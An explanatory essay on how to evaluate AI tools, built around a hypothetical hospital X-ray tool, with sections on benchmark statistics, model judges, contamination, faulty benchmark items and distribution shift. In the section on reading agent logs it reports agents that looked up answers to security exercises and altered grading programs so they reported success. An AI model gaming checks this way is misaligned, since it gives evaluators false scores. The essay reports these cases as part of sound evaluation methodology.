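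The group with 20 ill patients in 1,000 illustrates both warnings. A model that gives everyone a 2% risk has a Brier score of 0.0196, and one that gives everyone a risk of zero scores 0.02, although it is wrong about every ill patient. The X-ray tool is wrong about 100 patients, so if its flags count as probabilities of 1 and 0, it scores 0.1, which is five times as high (lower is better). Yet only the X-ray tool could sort a queue, because the other two give every patient the same risk. Another paper makes this point in its title, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

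Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit or a similar measure of usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for ill and healthy patients.

### Results by group

Any of these measures can differ between groups of patients. NIST notes that accuracy measurements "may include" results broken down by segments of the data, which leaves the decision to the evaluator. Rudolph and colleagues' data are a good reason to do so. In the radiologist's sample of 200 images from each group, the software at the vendor's default threshold found 71 of 93 pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in inpatients (76.3%) but only 22 of 47 in outpatients (46.8%). The combined rate of 66% doesn't apply to either group, and it depends on the mix of patients. The hospital X-rays more than three inpatients for each outpatient, and in that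 proportion the software would find about 72% of effusions.

The breakdown by patient group matters for the X-ray tool because the hospital wants to use it on emergency patients, and the company may have tested it mostly on ward patients. The choice of groups depends on who might be worse off. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues drew separate calibration plots for women before and after menopause.

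Breaking results down by group makes each sample smaller. Only about five of the 200 outpatients had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The software's sensitivity was 80% for outpatients and 76% for inpatients, but the 95% confidence interval for outpatients runs from 44.9% to 100%, which is too wide to tell whether they fare better or worse than inpatients.

### Scoring open-ended output

An X-ray tool's flag is either right or wrong, but someone or something has to decide whether a legal memo, a summary of an emergency visit or a conversation with a customer is good enough before it can be scored. A program can score a task cheaply and consistently if the task leaves a result it can check, such as code that passes its tests or a changed database entry. Experts can score almost anything with a rubric, a written list of what earns and loses points, but they are slow and expensive, and they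 disagree. Many companies therefore use another language model, which evaluators call a model judge, to read the output and return a verdict.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two scorers agree beyond chance. If p_a is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them says "pass", then

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two doctors who each approve 90 of 100 summaries would agree on 82 of them on average even if they approved at random (0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

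When most verdicts are the same, kappa can fall even though agreement rises. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people decide independently whether an AI agent had followed company policy in 120 customer-service conversations. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, here by looking up and changing records. The two annotators agreed on 65.0% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met, decided to judge only the final state of the records, and scored all the conversations again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, so the agreement expected by chance rose from about 49% to about 63%. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, nearly doubled, from 0.315 to 0.595. Whether the meeting appears to have helped therefore depends on which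 number is reported.

### When a program, a judge and a rule disagree

Im used these human labels to check automatic scorers. The conversations came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 tasks three times each under four set-ups, which gave 2,160 episodes. Three methods then scored every episode:

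- Native scoring, the benchmark's own program, compared the final database and the agent's actions with a reference answer.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the agent's actions without the reference answer.
- A simple rule compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading in 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%. Like the tool that measured a 10 mm nodule as 14 mm four times in a row, it was consistent but apparently wrong. Of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, the judge passed 929.

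The human labels show that the judge was mostly at fault. Annotators labeled whether the agent had handled each request correctly. Native scoring matched their labels in an estimated 81.8% of episodes, the rule in 76.6% and the judge in 58.4%. Passing every episode would have matched them in 56.8%. In 39.9% of all episodes, the judge passed work that the annotators had failed. The annotators failed about 43% of episodes, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those.

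Some of those failures were serious. In 11 of the 120 labelled episodes, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, perhaps because the conversations ended politely, and still passed them when it was given the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, passed 6 of the 11 without the document. With the document it passed none, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found entirely correct.

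The rule caught all 11 episodes, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because Im counted an episode only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the rule detects. The rule also uses a part of the answer key that the judge is not given. It does not check whether a change was correct, and it missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators found that the agent had wrongly made, botched or omitted a change. The rule is useful mainly because a company can apply it wherever it knows in advance which requests should lead to a change.

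The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because Im and a colleague were the only annotators, all the judges came from one vendor, and both agents were models from April 2025. On policy compliance, no scorer did better than answering "compliant" every time, and the annotators also found it hard to agree. The method still applies in other settings, because a model judge is a classifier like the X-ray tool, and an evaluator can draw up an error table for it before relying on its verdicts.

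The evaluator can also use such a table to correct the judge's average. Suppose a judge passes 93% of 2,000 legal memos. Lawyers read a random 100 of them and pass 80, while the judge passes 95 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on these 100 is 15 points too high, so the best estimate for the whole set is about 78%. This subtraction fails if the sampled memos or the raters are not typical, for example because volunteers skip the most sensitive material. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, handle that case by training a model to predict human ratings, partly from a judge's ratings, and by giving more weight to the kinds of human ratings that the sample under-represents. Their estimate is sound if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. It still assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text alike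 in the sample and in the setting it is meant to represent. They tested the method on fully or partly simulated data.

### Reading the agent's log

Native scoring can be wrong too. An agent's log contains its instructions, every step it took and the grading of its final answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, an earlier benchmark from the company behind tau2-bench. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and that the more capable agents failed more often, which would be odd if the tasks were merely hard. Two model judges then read the logs without seeing the official result and decided whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

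Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the reference answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in another eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Removing these tasks raised the average estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The average was bound to rise somewhat, because dropping tasks that agents fail always raises it. The two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. The manual check is evidence against the suspicion that a few of these tasks were difficult rather than faulty. So is a separate 2025 analysis, in which Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults.

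Logs can also show that a score is too high. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from several organisations in which agents found the answers to security exercises in blog posts, copied a bug fix from the later history of the code, or altered the grading program so that it reported success. In each case the benchmark recorded a pass, though the agent had not shown the skill being tested.

Two systems with equal scores can fail in different ways. On the sound τ-Bench tasks where the customer pushes for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were roughly equal. An airline would rather have an agent that fails by doing nothing than one that issues refunds against policy, and NIST also wants measurements to account for the greater harm some failures cause.

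In three of Im's four set-ups, a second model checked each change before the agent made it. In one episode, this checker rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was in the record, at character 950, but the checker's software had cut off every message after 800 characters. This fault was visible in the logs, but native scoring showed only that the episode had failed.

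The most serious objection to log analysis is that logs are so long that evaluators need model judges to read them, and so must again establish whether a judge can be trusted. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and they ask evaluators to check the judge's labels against human ones on logs that were not used to write the rubric. Im's results suggest that this is the right precaution, since a judge that only had to label episodes as successes or failures passed nearly all of them, and adding the policy document did not reliably help.

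### Where computed scores stop

Even a perfect error table or a carefully read log doesn't show what a user does with the output. Net benefit comes closest to measuring usefulness, but its formula treats every flag as if the doctor acted on it. If the radiologists dismiss 30 of the X-ray tool's 90 correct flags because half of all its flags have been false alarms, only 60 of the 100 patients with pneumonia benefit from the flags, even though the tool's sensitivity is still 90%.

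## Choosing test cases and stating the uncertainty

An error table describes only the cases in the test. Its rates also apply to the hospital's emergency patients if the evaluator drew the test cases from those patients, but only within a margin of error that depends on the number of cases.

### Drawing the sample

The hospital's claim already defines which emergency patients are eligible. The evaluator lists all of them from the past twelve months, say 10,000, and picks test cases from the list at random. The list should cover a full year because pneumonia is more common in winter. A ready-made collection, such as a department's teaching images, is easier to obtain, but someone chose those images because they were clear or interesting. The collection therefore has too few of the blurred and ambiguous images that the tool will process every night.

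Cases can also drop out after sampling. Suppose the panel of radiologists cannot agree on 20 of 400 images, and the evaluator removes them. The test has probably lost its hardest cases. If the tool is right on 342 of the other 380, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on all 400 could be from 85.5% to 90.5%. The evaluator should at least report how many cases dropped out and why.

The developers should not see the sample or get repeated scores on it. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a tool on the same 400 cases, and each version's true accuracy is 88%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 90.5% on average, just by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but it still wouldn't be a real improvement. Similarly, if the hospital chooses its own alert threshold, it has to do so on one set of patients and measure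 the error rates on another.

### How wide the interval is

Even a random sample differs from the population by chance. Evaluators express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 · √[p(1 − p) / n].

If a system gets 90% of 400 test cases right, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is 90% plus or minus 2.9 points. Halving that margin would take 1,600 cases.

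The formula assumes that each case adds fresh information. Suppose instead that the 400 images are four from each of 100 patients. If an enlarged heart confuses the tool in one image, it will probably do so in the patient's other three. Statisticians call such groups clusters. With m cases per cluster and a correlation ρ between the results within a cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

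design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the margin grows by a factor of √2.5, from 2.9 to about 4.6 points. The 400 images carry as much information as 160 independent ones. An evaluator with a budget for 400 images should therefore take one from each of 400 patients. Test questions can also form clusters, for example when several are about the same text.

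A power analysis calculates, before a test, how many cases it needs. Comparing two systems takes more cases than many people expect. Suppose a new version is right in 90% of cases and the old one in 87%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each version is tested on different patients, each needs about 1,770. If both are tested on the same patients and exactly one of them is right in 7% of cases, about 600 patients are enough, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores.

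Comparing many systems also risks finding differences that do not exist. Six models make 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average if all six were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes a single statistical model for all the scores, with an overall test that controls this risk. For two models, it gives the same results as the methods for paired and clustered data that Miller set out in 2024. On real results from six models, the analysis could change which claims about the ranking a reader should believe. However, it has to be set up correctly, and the paper describes a first attempt that was set up incorrectly.

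### Including enough rare and costly cases

The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, but if one patient in ten has pneumonia, a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 patients with the disease. If the tool flags 36 of those 40, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%, so it might miss more than one in five patients with pneumonia. This interval uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple one for small samples.

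The hospital can include more patients who are ill in its sample by sampling some groups more heavily than others, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. In the invented example below, the evaluator divides the year's 10,000 patients by whether the original radiology report mentioned pneumonia, and selects 400 from each group. The panel then reads all 800 images without seeing the reports.

| | Report mentions pneumonia | Report does not | Estimate for the year |
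| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients in the sample | 400 | 400 | |
| Each sampled patient represents | 2.5 | 22.5 | |
| Panel finds pneumonia | 340 | 8 | 1,030 |
| Tool flags, among these | 320 | 3 | about 868 |
| Sensitivity | 94.1% | 37.5% | 84.2% |

The weighted estimate is that the tool flags 84.2% of ill patients, which is below the requirement. Without weighting, the result would have met the requirement, because the tool flagged 323 of the 348 ill patients in the sample, or 92.8%. The difference comes from eight patients whose pneumonia the original report did not mention. A hospital that chooses test cases by searching its reports for pneumonia will miss such patients. The estimate also depends heavily on them, because each represents 22.5 patients, and flagging one more of them would have raised it by 2.2 percentage points.

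Some errors are so harmful that the hospital will want almost none. If a tool makes no errors in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its error rate is about 3/n. So if the tool flags all 30 patients with a particularly dangerous form of pneumonia, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. To support a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, the hospital would need about 300 such patients and no misses. Few hospitals see that many in a year, so most would have to pool cases with other hospitals or make a weaker claim.

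### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

The hospital can sample from a list of real patients, but the questions in a language-model benchmark rarely come from a comparable list, so it is unclear what the margin of error around a benchmark score refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

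The two need different intervals. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For benchmark accuracy, this is the only source of uncertainty, and enough runs would remove it. For generalised accuracy, the choice of questions also matters, and more runs cannot help with that. Let B be the variance between questions (some are easier than others), W the average variance within a question (the model is inconsistent), n the number of questions and K the number of runs per question. Then

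variance of estimated benchmark accuracy = W / (nK),

variance of estimated generalised accuracy = B / n + W / (nK).

Suppose a model always answers 80% of 400 questions correctly and gets each of the others right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. The 95% margins come out as follows:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ± 2.2 points | ± 2.9 points |
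| 5 | ± 1.0 | ± 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 2.0 |

The usual formula gives an uncertainty of 2.9 points for a single run. This is correct for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, also notes. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show which would do better on similar questions.

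Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a third approach, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which other fields have long used. In a simple version, the probability p that model j answers question i correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ − dᵢ.

The evaluator assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates the abilities and the spread of the curve from all the answers together. Averaging p over the difficulties of the actual questions estimates benchmark accuracy, and averaging it over the whole curve estimates generalised accuracy. NIST's published comparison uses the GLMM for generalised accuracy.

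They tested the methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to the simple averages, but its intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on added assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check. If the questions' difficulties do not follow the assumed curve, a narrow interval could be misleading.

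The statistical model's estimates of question difficulty may be more useful than its narrower intervals. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels are poor.

A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied in different ways. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, and their results differed more between questions. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on the same question. By the formulas above, an evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of generalised accuracy should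 mainly add questions for "Penguins in a Table", whereas extra runs would help more for "Formal Fallacies".

Generalised accuracy does not solve the hospital's problem, because "similar questions" means questions that resemble the benchmark, not the hospital's work. Nobody drew the GPQA questions at random from a defined population, so the wider set they represent is partly hypothetical. The interval also rests on the assumptions that the questions are sound and new to the model, and neither is safe in practice.

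### Leakage and contamination

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the system during development. Suppose the company has four images of each patient and assigns 80% of the images at random to training and 20% to testing. For more than 99% of the test images, at least one other image of the same patient will be in the training set. The tool can then score well by recognising patients. The company can prevent this by assigning all of a patient's images to the same set, and it should also remove duplicates that have different file names.

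For language models the problem is usually called contamination, and it is harder to avoid because developers train the models on much of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, is a well-documented case. Each problem comes from a fault or request that had already been resolved in one of 12 public software projects. The model is given the description and the old code, and it succeeds if the change it writes passes tests it was not shown.

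OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points that exposure added to their scores. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen.

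### Faulty test items

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in the same study. It chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
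- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. In one case, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the description covered only one of them.
- Seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would then score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The sampling margin for such a score is about 3.4 points, ignoring that the problems come in 12 clusters, so the faults matter far more than chance does.

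Contamination can hide faults of this kind because faulty tests lower a score and memorized answers raise it, so the total can look believable despite both errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning used information about it from a later version of the software.

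OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were too easy to pass.

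Scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means that 587 of the 731 tasks passed. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but OpenAI's researchers put only about 30 tasks in that category. For the rest, the model may have memorized the original code or guessed what the hidden tests required.

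Both benchmarks reuse material that programmers wrote for each other, and the tests were meant to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for evaluation. That is expensive, but a cheaper precaution is for a buyer to read a few dozen test items, especially those that good systems fail, before trusting a score.

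### Guidance and tests on unseen data

NIST's guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, appears to still be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A final version may have a different number, since a related draft, announced in November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801. The responsible centre has been renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October.

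The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has built on the draft. Its *Best Practice*, posted on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible, preferring varied items, using power analysis to decide how many are needed, keeping questions or answers private, and reporting the uncertainty of every result.

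The Network also advises evaluators to divide the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. This prevents the best-of-ten problem described above but makes the final result less precise, because it rests on fewer items. With 500 items, the final set would have 100 to 150, and an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 5 to 6 percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. An evaluator who has nothing to adjust can use nearly all the items for the final test.

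NIST has also begun to run tests on data that developers never see. In the road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply unpublished datasets and developers to submit models. NIST runs the models itself and publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and one example model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the three tests:

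| Task | Test items | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs misses against false alarms |

Keeping test data secret greatly reduces the risk of contamination, but it makes faulty items harder to find. OpenAI and others could audit the SWE-bench tasks because the tasks were public. With a secret test, outsiders depend on the organiser to have the items checked, ideally by experts who did not write them. Developers who submit repeatedly could also use their scores to adapt to the test without seeing any of the images.

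A hospital could offer its X-rays to AITE and learn how several models perform on its own patients without publishing the images, though NIST is accepting very few datasets for now. A hospital that only reads the published results learns much less about how the models would perform on its patients. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

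## Designing tests of performance beyond the training data

The company's 90% came from images that it had collected itself. Developers usually shuffle such a collection, train on one part and test on the other. Because of the shuffling, both parts contain images from the same hospitals and scanners, taken and labelled by people with the same habits. Testing this way can expose a tool that memorised particular images, but it can't measure how well the tool works at a hospital that contributed no images. It would also miss a tool that relies on a scanner's corner mark, because the same mark appears in both parts.

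Researchers often call the two parts of a random split independent because no patient appears in both. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, disagree, since both parts come from one source. They consider a random split a poor test even of performance on that source, because it leaves less data for both training and testing, and a developer who dislikes the result can split the data again. They prefer bootstrapping, which repeats the training on many samples drawn from the full dataset and estimates how much the development score overstates the model's performance. This gives a better estimate for the same population but doesn't measure performance in any other.

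### What can change between the test and the ward

Let x be an image and y the diagnosis. The distribution of images and diagnoses together can be factored in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Distribution shift means that at least one of these factors differs between the test and the use. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out a popular taxonomy, which for the X-ray tool comes to this:

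- Input shift, or covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. The hospital sees more elderly patients than the company did, but a given image is as likely as before to mean pneumonia.
- Prevalence shift, or label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. More patients are ill in winter, but pneumonia looks the same. An ambiguous shadow is now more likely to be pneumonia, so the tool's probabilities are too low.
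- Concept shift: the relation between image and diagnosis itself changes. A new panel, for example, counts faint shadows as pneumonia that the old panel ignored.

Which of these to look for depends partly on where the reference answers come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image could have changed the reference answer. If a panel diagnoses from the image, editing it could change the diagnosis, and the evaluator should compare the patients and the panels' rules. If a laboratory test settles the diagnosis, editing the image would not change it, and the evaluator should compare how common the disease is and how it shows up in the lungs. The evaluator should compare the scanners in both cases. When two panels follow different rules, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except having people relabel at least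 some of the images.

The type of shift also depends on which inputs the tool receives. Suppose that a grey patch means pneumonia in 60% of patients with a fever and 20% of patients without one. If half of the patients with a patch have a fever, 40% of those with a patch have pneumonia. At a hospital where 90% of them have a fever, the figure is 56%. This is an input shift for a tool that receives both the image and the patient's temperature, but for a tool that receives only the image, the relation between image and diagnosis, p(y | x), has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners as a cause of input shift, but a scanner that blurs fine detail can also change p(y | x) by making two different conditions look alike.

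### Reweighting the X-ray tool's accuracy

Hospitals use fixed X-ray machines for patients who can come to them and portable ones for patients who can't leave their beds. Suppose the company breaks its 90% figure down by type of machine, and the hospital counts how many of its own images come from each type.

| | Accuracy in the company's test | Share of the company's images | Share of the hospital's images |
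| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed scanner | 92% | 90% | 40% |
| Portable scanner | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Both | | 90% accuracy | 80% accuracy |

The bottom row is a weighted average, accuracy = Σ (share of each kind) · (accuracy on that kind). For the hospital, 0.4 · 92% + 0.6 · 72% is 80%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change of this form sub-population shift, because the groups stay as they were and only their shares change. When cases differ in many recorded features, the evaluator can instead weight each test case by

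w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x).

Here each portable image gets a weight of 6 and each fixed-scanner image a weight of 0.44.

The calculation assumes that, for each kind of scanner, portable or fixed, the tool is as accurate on the hospital's images as on the company's. This can be false even if the tool and the scanners are identical, because accuracy can also depend on how many of the patients are ill. *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* reports on a detector used on patients with fever and a low white-cell count. Its sensitivity was about 88% for both kinds of scanner, but its specificity was 79.5% on fixed-scanner images and 63.3% on portable ones. About 27% of the patients with portable images had pneumonia, so its accuracy on those images was 70%. If only 10% had had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given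 an accuracy of 66%. Reweighting sensitivity and specificity separately, then applying the hospital's own prevalence, is therefore safer.

Reweighting also can't provide evidence about cases missing from the test. If the company had tested no portable images, p_test(x) would be zero for them and the weight would be undefined. With only a few, the estimate is imprecise. In a test of 1,000 images, the original 90% has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The reweighted 80% has a margin of about 5.3 points because it depends mainly on 100 portable images.

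Once the hospital has tested the tool itself, it can check whether the mix explains the whole difference. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in average performance into two parts, which for groups become

change = Σ (new share − old share) · old accuracy + Σ new share · (new accuracy − old accuracy).

Suppose the hospital measures 77% overall, with 92% on fixed-scanner images and 67% on portable ones. The change of mix accounts for 10 of the 13 lost points, and the tool's drop in performance on portable images accounts for the other 3. Only those 3 points are evidence that something besides the mix has changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that this division works only for kinds of input that occur in both places.

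### Holding out periods, sites and groups

A developer can make a split more demanding by holding out whole groups of images instead of individual ones. The easiest way is to train on older images and test on the latest year's. A good result shows that the system still performs well despite whatever changed at the same hospitals in that year. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers, some of which call this a weak form of external validation because only the date differs. The developer also has to train without the images that best represent current patients.

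Holding out whole hospitals is more informative. In internal-external cross-validation, the developer trains the model on all hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every hospital before training the final model on all the data. Collins and colleagues describe its use for a model that predicts which adults with covid-19 will deteriorate. The data covered 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK, and the AUROC in the held-out regions ranged from 0.75 to 0.77. The range is more useful than the average. A tool that scored 95% at eight hospitals and 60% at a ninth would average 91%, which could mislead a hospital resembling the ninth. Developers can hold out other groups in the same way, such as all images from one manufacturer's scanners.

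The main drawback is the repeated training, which can require too much computation for a large model. The result supports the claim that this way of building a model works at hospitals like those in the collection. But hospitals that contributed to one project may resemble each other more than they resemble the buyer's hospital. The final model has also not been tested at an unseen hospital, since each test used a temporary model trained without one of the sites.

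### Changing the inputs on purpose

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so an evaluator can't tell from a fall in accuracy at one of them what caused it. Editing the images lets the evaluator change one thing at a time. For the X-ray tool, the evaluator could cover the corner mark, lower the resolution or add the blur of a moving patient, and count how many flags change. If covering the mark removes flags, the tool relies on the mark. *RadEdit* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make more complex edits that imitate a new scanner, a different population or a different appearance of the disease.

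D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Such a model's predictions should depend on the patient's condition, not the hospital's routine. The researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Predictions got worse, which showed that the models had relied partly on which tests staff ordered and when. The researchers concede that both edits also removed some medical information; for example, kidney function varies over the day. An evaluator therefore needs someone who knows the field to decide which edits should leave the answer unchanged.

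These tests require little beyond computing time and expert advice. One failure can refute a claim that the tool ignores some feature, but a pass covers only the edits tested. Blurring an image from a fixed scanner also doesn't reproduce a portable image, for which the patient is often lying down and the heart looks larger. Evaluators should therefore use edits to find out why a tool fails, not to estimate how often it will fail at the hospital.

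### New data from an independent team

A stronger test uses patients whom the developer had no part in choosing. Binuya and colleagues report that outside researchers should ideally run it, and that a common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. If one emergency patient in ten has pneumonia, the team needs about 1,000 patients and a panel to diagnose them all. (Newer methods calculate the number from the precision that the evaluator wants.)

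Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays from one hospital, 329 of them portable. They kept the vendors' thresholds and used CT scans to establish what each patient had. CT is better evidence than a radiologist's report, but relying on it restricted the study to patients who had a scan within 14 days, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. Doctors don't order a CT for everyone, so these patients are probably not typical. The scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but the main sensitivity figures leave out the 1,592 that radiologists classed as not apparent on the X-ray. That is fair for comparing two tools that read X-rays, but a hospital that wants to know how many ill patients will go unflagged also needs figures that include those 1,592 abnormalities.

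An outside test supports a claim about how the tested version performs in patients like those tested, at about the time of the test. Good results in many places make success in another more likely but don't guarantee it. Collins and colleagues argue that each intended population needs its own test. They also suspect that researchers mostly publish favourable results, because journals show little interest in outside tests and developers have little reason to report a failure. They object to calling a model "validated" just because someone has done a validation study, since many models perform poorly in these studies.

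### A prospective test in the intended setting

In a prospective test, the hospital fixes the tool's version, the threshold and the pass mark, then runs the tool on patients as they arrive. At first it can hide the flags from the radiologists so that a bad tool can't harm patients. The tool has to process every image the department produces, including the cropped and mislabelled ones that researchers tend to leave out of datasets.

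With 10,000 eligible patients a year, the hospital would need about five weeks to see 1,000 of them, and the results would still come from one season. The hospital also pays for installation and for the panel. It gets direct evidence on the two error rates in its claim, but it doesn't learn whether radiologists would read flagged images within 20 minutes, because they see no flags during the test. Another hospital also can't simply adopt the result.

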